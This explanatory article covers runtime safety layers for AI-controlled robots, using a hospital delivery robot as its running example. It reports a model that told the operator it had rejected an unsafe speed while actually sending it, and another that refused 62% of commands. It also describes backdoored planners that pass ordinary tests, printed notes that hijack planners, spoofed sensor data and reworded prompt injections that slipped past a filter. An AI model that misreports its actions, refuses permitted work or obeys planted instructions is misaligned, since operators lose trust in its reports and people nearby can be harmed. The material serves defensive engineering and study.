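# Runtime safety layers for embodied AI: input validation, action interception, liveness monitoring and tamper-evident logging

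## What a runtime safety layer is and where it sits in a robot

A runtime safety layer checks, limits, stops or records a robot's behaviour while the robot is running. It sits outside the AI model that chooses the robot's actions, and can be a short program on the robot's main computer or a separate certified computer with its own wire to the brakes. Engineers build these layers for embodied AI, meaning AI systems that sense and act on the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. Not every robot counts as embodied AI, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues note in *From bits to atoms* (2026). For example, a factory arm that repeats a preprogrammed weld has no learned model linking what it senses to what it does.

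Engineers can test that weld before the arm performs it on a customer's car, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may receive a new instruction and respond with a motion that nobody has tested. A runtime layer is meant to catch the errors that testing missed.

### One instruction, from the nurse to the wheels

The running example is an invented wheeled robot that carries meals and medicines around a hospital. It weighs 60 kg and may travel at up to 1.0 m/s, a slow walk. Its brakes start to act 0.2 s after a fault and slow it at 2 m/s², so it needs 0.45 m to stop from full speed. It must keep 0.3 m clear of people and objects. A distance sensor measures the space ahead ten times a second (10 Hz), and a motion controller updates the wheel speeds fifty times a second (50 Hz). A language model is the planner, which turns an instruction and observations into a sequence of actions.

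Suppose a nurse tells the robot to take a tray to ward 4. Speech recognition turns the words into text, and the planner receives the text with the robot's position and perhaps a camera image. The planner outputs steps: drive to the lift, go up one floor, drive to the ward desk. Navigation software works out a path for each step. The motion controller converts the path into speed commands, and the motor electronics turn the wheels. Readings from the wheels and the distance sensor go back to the controller, which corrects the next command, and to the planner, which may revise the plan.

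Many robots use ROS 2, the second Robot Operating System, to carry these messages. It is an open-source framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2* that the first version lacked many features that production robots need, and that ROS 2 is a redesign from the ground up. The software on a ROS 2 robot runs as a set of programs called nodes. ROS 2's *Interfaces Topics Services Actions* guide lists the ways nodes communicate: topics for continuous streams such as sensor data, services for short requests with an immediate reply, and actions for long tasks with progress reports, such as driving to a given point. Each node also has parameters, or named settings, such as a maximum speed.

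In ROS 2, a node publishes data to a named topic, and every node that subscribes to that topic receives it. According to ROS 2's *Topics* guide, a subscriber generally works without identifying which node sent the data. This makes parts easy to swap, but it also means that a wheel controller subscribed to speed commands may act on a command from any node, unless someone adds a check. ROS 2 enforces the type of each field but has no automatic mechanism to enforce its meaning, so a distance in centimetres is accepted where metres are expected.

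According to ROS 2's *Parameters* guide, each node by default creates services that let outside programs change its settings, called parameters, while it runs. A node can register a function that inspects each proposed change and can reject it, but this is optional. If the hospital robot's speed limit is an ordinary parameter, an outside program could raise it unless the parameter is protected.

### Models that output motion directly

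Some robots have no separate planner that writes out steps. Instead, a vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the motion directly. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main designs. RT-2 represents movements as tokens, the units of text a language model produces, so it generates motion the same way it generates text. The π series attaches a separate network for continuous control to a pretrained vision-language model.

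A safety layer can check a written plan and reject it before the robot moves, but a model that goes straight from pixels to motion may give it only the motion command to check. However, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that when the planner and controller are separate, mismatched timing or representations between them can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone.

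Many current robots combine the approaches. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes a common split in which a vision-language model interprets the task at 7 to 10 Hz and a small network produces movements at 120 to 200 Hz. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) adds a third level below these two that uses conventional control mathematics. In one system it cites, a planner picks a target point in the image at 2 Hz, a learned policy turns the target into waypoints at 30 Hz, and a conventional controller follows the waypoints.

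### Seconds for a decision, milliseconds for control

A large language model is much slower than any of these. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects language models to ROS 2 robots, and reports that the model accounted for 1 to 3 seconds of the delay, while carrying the message to the robot took between under 1 millisecond and 100 milliseconds. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) reports times for whole commands, including the model's queries to the sensors. The medians were 3.7 to 5.9 seconds for three cloud models and 1.26 seconds for a small model on a local graphics card.

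Newer models are more capable but often even slower. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could manipulate objects without task-specific training, but took an average of 7.82 minutes per episode on one simulated benchmark, roughly nine times as long as specialised action models. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the median response took about 15 seconds, and one in ten took more than 44 seconds. The one to three seconds assumed for the hospital robot's planner is therefore optimistic.

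At 1.0 m/s every delay is also a distance:

| Interval | Time | Distance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| One update of the motion controller | 0.02 s | 2 cm |
| One reading of the distance sensor | 0.1 s | 10 cm |
| Fault to brakes | 0.2 s | 20 cm |
| Language-model decision, Cardenas and colleagues | 1–3 s | 1–3 m |
| Whole command, cloud medians, Bajrami and colleagues | 3.7–5.9 s | 3.7–5.9 m |

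If someone steps out of a doorway two metres ahead of a robot, a language-model planner may still be generating its response when the robot reaches them. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that fixed on-board monitors must enforce the time-critical rules, while the language model handles decisions that can wait for a conversational turn. This division seems hard to avoid while models take seconds to respond.

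### Four functions along the path

An input validator accepts or rejects commands, messages and sensor readings before the planner or controller uses them. The hospital robot needs one where it receives the nurse's words and another where it receives distance readings. A false reading of three clear metres can make the robot move just as a command can, but the second check is easy to forget because sensor readings don't look like commands.

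The action interceptor sits further along and allows, changes or blocks a proposed plan or motion command before it takes effect. It enforces the robot's safety limits, such as a top speed or a forbidden zone. Kim and colleagues divide the work between two gates. A decision gate screens whole plans and can send one back for replanning, and an action gate trims or blocks individual control commands on their way to the motors. The decision gate can catch a plan to leave medicines unattended in a public corridor before the robot moves. If a child runs into the corridor while the robot is driving down it, only the action gate can respond fast enough.

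Neither gate acts when nothing arrives, so a liveness monitor detects when a component has stopped, stalled or fallen behind, usually by checking for a heartbeat, a signal the component sends at regular intervals. The monitor then triggers a response, such as putting the robot in a safe state, where it stands still with the brakes on. In an early run by Bajrami and colleagues, with the camera disconnected and a person nearby, Gemini 2.5 Flash issued the stop command hundreds of times without finishing its reply, and the robot became unresponsive. They then capped the model at 20 tool calls per turn, and the cap took effect on 21 turns of the reported runs. The planner's process might well have kept sending a heartbeat throughout the stall, so a monitor also has to check that the component is making progress.

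In *ROSClaw*, each log entry holds the time, the observation, the proposed action, the decision to allow or block it, the reason and the outcome. The system records each proposed action before deciding on it, so the log includes blocked actions too. Basic recording is easy in ROS 2 because a recorder can subscribe to a topic without disturbing the nodes already using it. A tamper-evident log must also make it possible to detect whether entries were later changed or deleted, which ordinary recording does not.

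### Why not train the model to be safe?

Developers already train models to behave safely, and it helps. But Kim and colleagues object that training creates no barrier between the model's decision and the motors. When a trained model errs in a situation its training didn't cover, nothing else stops the robot from acting on the error.

Bajrami and colleagues wrote five safety rules into each model's instructions, including a cap of 30% speed with a person closer than 1.0 m and a full stop below 0.5 m. They then ran scripted sessions of 100 commands with synthetic sensor readings. Over five sessions with the full conversation history, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the small open model qwen3:8b 156 times. These are small models by late-2026 standards, and the rules were in the prompt rather than in the training, so I wouldn't assume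 the same rates for a current frontier model.

In one logged turn, the operator asked for 50% speed while a person was 0.6 m away. GPT-4o-mini checked the sensors and replied that it had rejected the command, but it sent a command that moved the robot at 50% speed. Anyone monitoring only the text would have seen a refusal. An interceptor that compared the commanded speed with the cap would have caught the error.

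Models can also be too cautious. A larger local model, qwen3:30b, reached zero violations in simulation by refusing 62% of commands outright. Refusals and halts like these, which block safe behaviour, are called false stops. A delivery robot with that many false stops would complete very few deliveries.

Changing the model also changes how often forbidden actions are proposed. Cardenas and colleagues had four models control the same robot under the same limits, and this rate differed between models by a factor of up to 4.8. The speed limit set outside the model stayed at 1.0 m/s for all four.

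Fixed checks cannot enforce a rule such as "do not hand the tool blade-first", because no sensor threshold captures it. For such hazards, the model's own judgement may be the best protection available. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat runtime guardrails as a complement to safe model design. A second AI model can judge the first, but Kim and colleagues caution that models with overlapping training data may fail on the same cases.

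### Accidents and attacks

Feng and colleagues describe the traditional distinction between safety, which concerns random faults and unintended interactions, and security, which concerns deliberate attacks. On a robot, accidental and deliberate causes often lead to the same collision. For example, either a stray reflection or an attacker's laser pulse can blind a laser distance sensor.

The distinction still matters when designing a check. A range test on the hospital robot's distance sensor catches a broken unit that reports minus four metres, but it would miss an attacker who chose a believable number. Fault statistics don't help much against attackers either, because someone can make two sensors fail together even if they rarely do so by chance. Sinha and colleagues distinguish a further case, misalignment, in which the robot violates people's values although nobody attacked it and the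 user meant well.

### The reference monitor

The computer security standard for this kind of gatekeeper comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a legitimate user's program might seize control of the system. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. On a robot, the planner corresponds to the untrusted program and the motors to the protected device.

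The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- **It is always invoked.** A check on the hospital robot's main speed topic is worthless if the motors also obey a second topic. Cardenas and colleagues address this with a list of permitted interfaces, and on their wheeled robot they disabled service calls and parameter changes altogether.
- **It resists tampering.** A planner that can rewrite the 1.0 m/s limit has no limit, which is why protection against being switched off needs a design of its own.
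- **It is small enough to verify.** Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof. An engineer can examine every line of a function that compares a speed with 1.0. Nobody can do that for a language model with billions of parameters.

Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the operating system ran with that check turned off, even when acting on the user's behalf. The design still failed if the operating system was counted as part of the monitor, because the operating system and its supporting software had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

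The same problem can arise in robots. *ROSClaw* checks every speed command the model issues directly. When the model instead sends a destination to the navigation software, *ROSClaw* checks and logs the request, and the navigation software generates the speed commands itself. By Anderson's reasoning, the navigation software is then part of the safety mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. Placing an interceptor after the controller, right before the motors, removes the need to trust the navigation software. Cardenas and colleagues describe their design as "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates".

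The analogy with a 1972 mainframe has limits. Anderson assumed working hardware and left user identification, physical security and protected communications to other measures, whereas a robot's interceptor depends on sensors that drift, break and accept false signals. What the layer should permit also changes from moment to moment, since a speed of 1.0 m/s is fine in an empty corridor but dangerous half a metre from a patient. Refusing a request to read a file on a mainframe has no further effect, but a 60 kg robot moving at full speed may keep rolling after a command is refused, so the layer also needs a way to apply the brakes.

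## Listing the threats and deciding which layer answers each

Each of the four layers stops only some threats, so an engineer has to match threats to layers before building the layers. The engineer lists the harms the robot could cause, the entry points that could lead to them, and who could reach each entry point, then finds the last place where something could still stop each harm.

### From harms to entry points

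The hospital robot can do harm without hitting anyone. It could take medicine to the wrong ward, park across a fire door, or send pictures of patients to a stranger. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

The brakes are the last place to stop a collision, and they have to be triggered while the person is at least 0.75 m away (0.45 m to stop plus 0.3 m of clearance). Braking doesn't prevent medicine from going to the wrong ward, because the robot may drive there safely. The last chance to prevent that mistake is just before the robot releases the tray. The last place to stop the pictures is the robot's network connection, which none of the four layers guards, so the hospital also needs ordinary network security.

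An entry point is any place where someone could change what the robot acts on, including places that don't look like a way to give orders. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) describes a conversation app for the Reachy Mini robot whose settings interface had no login. Anyone who could reach it over the network could replace the language model's standing instructions.

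*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies each attack by where the attacker first corrupts the system. It distinguishes twelve such places, from the model's supply chain to motor control. Suppose a visitor tapes up a notice telling robots to leave their trays in the corridor. The camera works and the model reads the text correctly, but the planner wrongly treats the notice as an order. A test for faulty images would pass this image. If the visitor instead shines a bright light into the camera, the image itself is wrong and the test might catch the attack.

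The next step is to write down who could reach each entry point. A visitor can talk to the robot or hold up a sign. Someone in the next room may be within Bluetooth range, and anyone on the hospital's network may be able to send the robot messages. The company that tuned the planner could have changed it before delivery.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a database, launched on 2 December 2026, of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical contact. About half of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix, so a hospital can't rely on updates alone.

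An entry point is not safe just because using it takes expertise. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI tools can now automate attacks that once required deep knowledge of ROS. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) also consider attackers with no inside knowledge the most common kind, although such attackers need more trial and error.

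### The threats and the four layers

The table applies these steps to the hospital robot. "No help" means that a layer neither limits the harm nor helps anyone reconstruct it afterwards. The safety controller is the separate certified computer wired to the brakes.

| Threat | Input validator | Action interceptor | Liveness monitor | Tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | No help: the input was sound | Rejects a forbidden plan, limits the motion | No help unless the model stalls | Keeps the proposal and the decision |
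| Malicious instruction | Rejects unauthorised people and tasks | Blocks whatever breaks a limit | No help | Keeps the request and its source |
| Misleading text or object in the scene | Can mark scene text as information, not orders | Blocks whatever breaks a limit | No help | Helps if it keeps the image |
| Backdoored model | Removes some trigger words; no help if the trigger is an object | Blocks whatever breaks a limit | No help | Links the action to the input |
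| False sensor data | Catches impossible or conflicting readings | No help if it relies on the same sensor | Catches a silent sensor, not a plausible lie | Keeps the readings |
| Hijacked network message | Rejects senders that fail authentication | Limits the motion if the message has to pass through it | Catches missing messages | Keeps messages that pass a recording point |
| Crashed process | No help | No help if it acts only when a command arrives | Brings the robot to a safe state | Keeps the last events |
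| Compromised main computer | No help once the attacker is in | Helps only on the safety controller | Helps only on the safety controller; an attacker can fake heartbeats | Protects earlier entries if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Altered log | No help | No help | No help unless the logger stops | Reveals the change |

The liveness monitor doesn't help with about half the threats in the table, because a deceived robot usually keeps running. The log doesn't stop anything, but it may be the only way to learn afterwards why the robot moved.

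False sensor data can make a working interceptor approve an unsafe action. If the distance sensor reports three clear metres when a patient is standing one metre away, the interceptor will approve a speed that is safe only at three metres. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help more than a stricter limit.

Hijacked messages are hard to catch by their form because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a message can follow the protocol and still tell the robot to do something physically unsafe. They also cite internet-wide scans showing that outsiders could reach the sensors and motors of exposed ROS robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker on the local network could cut off the operator of a Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces, and prevent them from regaining control. A stop button in an app is therefore a poor last defence, since the attacker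 may be blocking the connection it depends on.

Published research covers some parts of the table better than others. Liu and colleagues catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 2026. The defences concentrate on checking actions and monitoring the running robot, with much less attention to the model's long-term memory, the message-passing software and communication between robots. Liu and colleagues caution that the counts reflect what researchers study, not how often attacks happen.

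If the hospital bought a second robot, communication between the two would become a possible route of attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, cites an experiment in which one compromised robot spread malicious intent through a team controlled by language models. Each robot should therefore check messages from its teammates as strictly as messages from an unknown sender.

### A backdoor that passes ordinary tests

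A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with robot planners in a common arrangement, where many robots share a large model on a server and each adds a small set of parameters tuned for its own job. The attacker could not touch the robot's hardware or the shared model. They needed only to supply the tuning data or get into the tuning process, and later to get a trigger word into a request.

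Across seven open models, the backdoored planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the intended harmful steps when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of harmful steps by the researchers' measure. In simulations of six household tasks, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate with the backdoor than without it, so a buyer who tested only ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. In a test on a real robot, an arm asked to serve an apple ended up cutting a toy hand with a toy knife.

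The models were fairly small, the tasks were all domestic, and the team did not test proprietary models, so the exact rates may not apply to a hospital robot with a frontier planner. The concealment is the more general worry, because many backdoor scans look for a single trigger with one strong effect, and Al Nahian and colleagues trained models with as many as 20 triggers. The team suggests several defences but did not test them. The same group has since designed PROTEA, which, according to Popular Science, reviews a robot's plan step by step.

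On the hospital robot, an input validator could reduce the nurse's sentence to an item and a ward, so a stray trigger word would never reach the planner. That wouldn't stop TrojanRobot, a backdoor that *SoK* describes, because its trigger is a physical object. The interceptor would still hold the robot to 1.0 m/s and 0.3 m of clearance whatever the trigger, but those limits would not catch a hidden plan to take one patient's medicine to another permitted ward.

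### Taking over the whole computer

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a way to take full control of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot weighing about 40 kg. An attacker within Bluetooth range could do so through the channel that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, and an infected robot could in principle infect others nearby. These flaws had little to do with the robot's AI model. The US vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-35027* (NVD) lists the same flaw in three other Unitree models. Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes.

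Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, also found that the G1's internal messages were unencrypted and that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. Yet they judged its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that one required access to the robot's network, while the other started from Bluetooth range and reached the computer that controls the robot's walking. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry on the Bluetooth flaw by the Spanish cyber security agency INCIBE, classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function, the same basic mistake as on Reachy Mini's settings interface.

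In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks. Laflamme showed the attack spreading between robots, but tested only two in one room. Unitree closed a related hole in its cloud service in July. It reportedly released firmware in September that blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme had not checked that fix.

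An attacker could reach a G1 with an internet connection from much further away. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao describe taking over any such robot through a flaw in Unitree's cloud services. They also ran code with full control of the system by giving the robot's AI agent malicious instructions. A threat in the "malicious instruction" row can therefore lead to one in the "compromised main computer" row if the planner is allowed to run programs.

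Authentication and input validation on the setup channel could have kept out the Bluetooth attackers. Once an attacker has full control of a computer, software checks on it offer little protection, because the attacker can change or stop them. If an attacker took over the hospital robot this way, a safety controller that accepted no settings from the main computer could still limit the robot's speed to 1.0 m/s and apply the brakes.

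### Train the model, add one filter or build separate modules

Engineers disagree about where most safety effort should go. Some would train safety into the model, because it may recognise a hazard that no fixed rule covers, such as a confused patient reaching for someone else's tablets. Kim and colleagues accept that training can substantially reduce harmful outputs. A model that rarely proposes anything dangerous also causes fewer false stops.

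But real-world data contain few catastrophic failures to learn from, as Kim and colleagues note, and an attacker may be able to disable the safe behaviour a model learned in training. Sinha and colleagues describe how a robot's model could inherit a backdoor from the language model it was built on, so that an innocent phrase such as "for testing only" suppresses its safe behaviour. Training also doesn't protect against an intruder who bypasses the model and commands the motors directly.

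Others would rely on one external filter, usually a check on motion. Such a filter can be small enough to verify completely and fast enough to act before a collision, and it works regardless of why the planner went wrong. For preventing collisions, it is probably the best single safeguard the hospital could add. However, it needs an accurate description of how the robot moves and which states are unsafe, and it would let the robot gently place a soft toy on a hot stove.

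A learned filter could cover more of these hazards, but it can also be wrong. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a model that predicts the results of actions rates a dangerous action as safe with high confidence.

Kim and colleagues argue instead for several specialised modules outside the model, which every plan and command must pass through. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might stop the robot while it is still holding the pan. If the modules share information, the one that assesses hazards can widen the clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, and the one that controls motion can slow the robot down and reroute it.

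This example is based on reasoning, not an experiment, and the paper doesn't measure how much safer a modular robot would be. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that modules that are each as cautious as possible can together stop the robot from doing anything useful, and that checks using large models add delay. Even so, the table supports their position over relying on a single filter, since no column answers every threat.

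In their design, a guardrail should share no training data, parameters or training objectives with the model it checks. The Unitree flaws suggest that it shouldn't share a computer with the model either. If every module runs on the hospital robot's main computer, one intruder can disable them all. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack defeats several layers at once. The speed limit is simple enough to move to the safety controller. A plan check that needs a large model probably isn't, so it would have to run on another machine, such as a hospital server, and the robot would need a rule for when the connection drops.

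## Checking commands, messages and sensor data before the AI uses them

A bad command is easiest to stop before the planner or the motion controller acts on it. An input validator should check different things for different inputs, because a network message may come from an impostor and a distance reading may be wrong even when the sensor is genuine.

### Who sent the message, and when

A digital signature lets the robot confirm where an order came from. Suppose the hospital's task system orders the robot to take a tray to ward 4. The system computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the robot checks it with the matching public key. If someone changes the ward number on the way, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can produce a new signature that passes.

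After verifying the order's signature, the validator must also check that the sender is allowed to make that request. For example, the hospital might let the kitchen's computer order meal deliveries but not medicine deliveries. The validator then checks that each field is present and has the right type, that the ward exists, and that the speed is between 0 and 1.0 m/s. ROS 2 enforces only the types, so the developer has to write the other checks.

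An attacker who can't forge a message may still record a genuine one and send it again, which is called a replay attack. For example, yesterday's order to take medicine to ward 4 still has a valid signature today. Timestamps limit the problem, because the robot can reject any order older than, say, two seconds. However, the sender's and robot's clocks must agree, and a copy sent within those two seconds still works. To block those copies too, the sender can number its messages, and the robot can accept a message only if its number is higher than the last one from that sender. The robot then has to store the last number so that it survives a crash.

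In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), Chepuri and Srivastava apply these ideas to whole missions, and their main example is also a hospital delivery robot. Software turns the operator's request into a form that lists the robot, the package, the permitted areas, the expiry time and a single-use random number. The form is signed after the operator confirms it. Because the signature covers the robot's identity, nobody can use the mission on a different robot, which might be stronger or have access to more rooms. The robot also keeps a register of completed missions. The random number gives no protection if a restart wipes that register, so the register needs storage that survives a crash.

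### What ROS 2's security features cover

ROS 2 has optional security features, called SROS2, that do part of this checking. When an engineer turns them on, programs prove their identity with keys and certificates before they exchange data, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. A signed permissions file lists the topics each program may publish to or read from. On the hospital robot, this file could let only the motion controller publish wheel speeds.

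In *RIPA* (2026), Dorzhiev notes that ROS 2 robots commonly run with security features such as authentication turned off. Turning on authentication is an obvious first step because it would stop an unauthorised program from publishing messages.

The features offer much less protection against an authorised program that an attacker has taken over. Suppose the attacker controls the program that reads the hospital robot's distance sensor. That program holds a valid key and has permission to publish distances, so ROS 2 will deliver its false distances as genuine. The permissions still limit the damage somewhat, because the program can't publish wheel speeds. But an attacker with full control of the main computer, as on the Unitree robots, may be able to copy the keys of every program on it.

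In their survey of attacks on embodied agents, Liu and colleagues cite research showing that key stores and configuration files remain open to attack even with ROS 2 security on. Only 2 of the 61 defences they catalogued cover the message-passing software and network. They also point out that a false message, which might have misled one controller on an older robot, can now do more harm because other software may turn it into text and give it to a language model as trusted evidence.

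Topic permissions are also too coarse to express a nurse's request. They can let the planner publish destinations, but they can't restrict it to ward 4 for this delivery. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest using SROS2 to protect each program's identity and checking the signed mission separately.

### Is the sensor reading plausible?

A range check catches only impossible readings, such as minus four metres, so the validator needs other tests for believable ones.

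A rate check measures how fast the readings change. At full speed, the robot can get only about 10 cm closer to a wall between two readings. But a person stepping out of a doorway can cut the distance from three metres to one in an instant. The robot should therefore respond immediately to a sudden short reading, but wait for confirmation of a sudden long one before it speeds up.

A cross-sensor check compares readings that ought to agree. If the wheels have turned far enough to move the robot 50 cm towards a wall but the measured distance hasn't changed, either a sensor is wrong or the wheels are slipping. The robot can't tell which from the disagreement alone, so it should assume the shorter of the two distances. Each reading also needs a timestamp, because at full speed the robot will have moved 30 cm since a reading taken 0.3 s ago. The liveness monitor handles sensors that stop sending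 readings.

Dorzhiev tested a controller that had no such checks. One program converted laser distance readings into a short description of the surroundings, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used it to choose the next movement. When another program published false readings, the model acted on them in all 90 trials, either turning away from an obstacle that didn't exist or stopping. In one set of trials, it stopped even though the description listed the way ahead as clear, because every other direction appeared blocked.

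Dorzhiev considers this result unsurprising because the controller did not compare the readings with another sensor or with earlier readings. It was also receiving no live sensor data alongside the false readings. An attacker with this access to an unsecured robot could command the wheels directly, but false readings are harder to notice because the planner itself issues the commands and the log shows a robot responding sensibly to obstacles.

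### The innovation test

A sharper check compares each reading with a prediction. If the robot's last estimate put a wall 2.10 m away and it has since driven 0.10 m towards it, the sensor should now report 2.00 m. Engineers call the gap between the measured and predicted values the innovation, written r. Some gap is normal, so the test squares it and divides by S, the variance that engineers expect the gap to have:

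score = r² / S

S combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. With standard deviations of 0.08 m for the prediction and 0.06 m for the sensor, S is 0.0064 + 0.0036 = 0.01 m², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1 m for the gap. If the sensor reports 2.30 m, r is 0.30 m and the score is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9.

If errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of good readings score below 6.63. A validator with that threshold would flag the 2.30 m reading and any other reading with a gap of more than about 26 cm.

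It would also flag one good reading in a hundred. At ten readings a second, that is a false alarm about every 10 seconds, which is far too often for a robot that stops each time. If the validator requires three flagged readings in a row, the chance falls to one in a million, or about one false alarm in 28 hours. But the third flagged reading comes 0.2 s after the first, and a robot at full speed travels another 20 cm in that time.

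The figure of 28 hours also assumes that errors are independent, but sensor errors often aren't. For example, a shiny floor can spoil several consecutive readings. If one good reading in a hundred still exceeds the threshold, but half of those are immediately followed by another, three in a row would occur about every 80 seconds.

A flagged reading may be correct. If the robot predicts 2.00 m and a patient steps out 1.20 m ahead, the correct reading scores 64. A validator that discarded it as a fault would leave the robot driving towards the patient. The robot should brake at once for an unexpectedly short reading and apply the three-in-a-row rule only to unexpectedly long ones, relying on the shorter, predicted distance until the third reading arrives.

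Small errors in the same direction can pass the test indefinitely, because the robot blends each accepted reading into its next estimate. With the uncertainties above, a Kalman filter, the standard method for this, moves the estimate 64% of the way from the prediction to the reading. Suppose a drifting or manipulated sensor always reports 0.10 m more than the robot predicts. Each reading scores only 1, but it pushes the estimate another 0.064 m too far, and the next prediction starts from there. After one second, the robot's estimate puts the wall 0.64 m further away than it is, an error larger than the robot's 0.45 m stopping distance.

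In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu and colleagues warn that when a robot plans by predicting future states, a small error in its estimate of the current state can similarly grow, both in the predictions and in the robot's actual movements.

Averaging helps detect steady errors. Over ten readings, independent random errors largely cancel and the variance of the average gap falls to 0.001 m², so a steady gap of 0.10 m scores 10 and fails the check. But ten readings take a full second, and a slower drift takes longer to detect. A sensor that has read 10 cm too long from the start may produce no gap once the estimate has settled. This is another reason to add a second sensor of a different kind, which wouldn't share the first one's drift.

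### Instructions and text in the scene

Language has no equivalent of a range check, and attackers exploit this by slipping instructions into material the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Early defences for robots relied heavily on the prompt. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (2024), which Dorzhiev cites, proposed secure prompting for a robot controlled by GPT-4o.

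In *SafeEmbodAI* (2024), Zhang, Braunl and colleagues combined such a prompt with two other measures. The structured prompt separated the robot's task and rules from the operator's words and the sensor images, and included a warning that the instruction might come from an attacker. The system also gave the model its previous commands and their results, and a fixed rule rejected forward moves that would end too close to an obstacle. The team tested GPT-4o on a simulated robot that had to find a red can despite planted instructions meant to mislead it.

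With these measures, the model flagged an attack in 32% to 53% of steps, depending on the obstacles, compared with 0% to 19% without the measures. These are percentages of all steps, including those with no attack, so they aren't the share of attacks caught. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report a false rejection rate.

The headline improvement of 267% is in a score for task progress, which rose from 0.12 to 0.44 out of 1 under attack, with both fixed and moving obstacles. The score also rose without any attack, from 0.30 to 0.64, so much of the benefit may have come from better navigation.

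A classifier can also label each message safe or malicious before the planner reads it. Dorzhiev built one with two stages for a simulated ROS 2 robot that read text through its camera. The first stage used fixed rules to check for suspicious words and patterns. In the second, a small language model classified most of the messages that the rules marked as doubtful. If the model failed to answer, the filter blocked the message, a design known as fail-closed.

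The filter stopped every attack pattern it was built for and refused none of 20 harmless commands. When Dorzhiev reworded the attacks, 58 of 570 trials (10.2%) got through, all from two of the 19 rewordings. The fixed rules passed both as clean, so the language model never checked them. The filter's performance therefore depended on its word list, and a different choice of rewordings could have produced a very different rate.

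The absence of false rejections is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that refuses one harmless command in seven would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 20. Each of the 20 commands also named a single zone, so they did not test the rule that blocks any message naming both zones. A similar rule on the hospital robot might reject an order to take a tray from the pharmacy to ward 4.

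### A note on the table

An attacker may need only a printed note to hijack a robot. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the scene and asked three models to plan the arm's next move, but never moved the arm. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note for comparison.

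Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the command. Telling the model the full sorting rule raised the notes' overall success rate on Gemini to 41%, because some notes could now be mistaken for a change to the rule.

The team then tried three defences. The first warned the model in its prompt to ignore text in the scene. The second asked the same model, in a separate call, whether its plan matched the original command. The third covered all text in the image before the model saw it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

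| Model | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Second check | Text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

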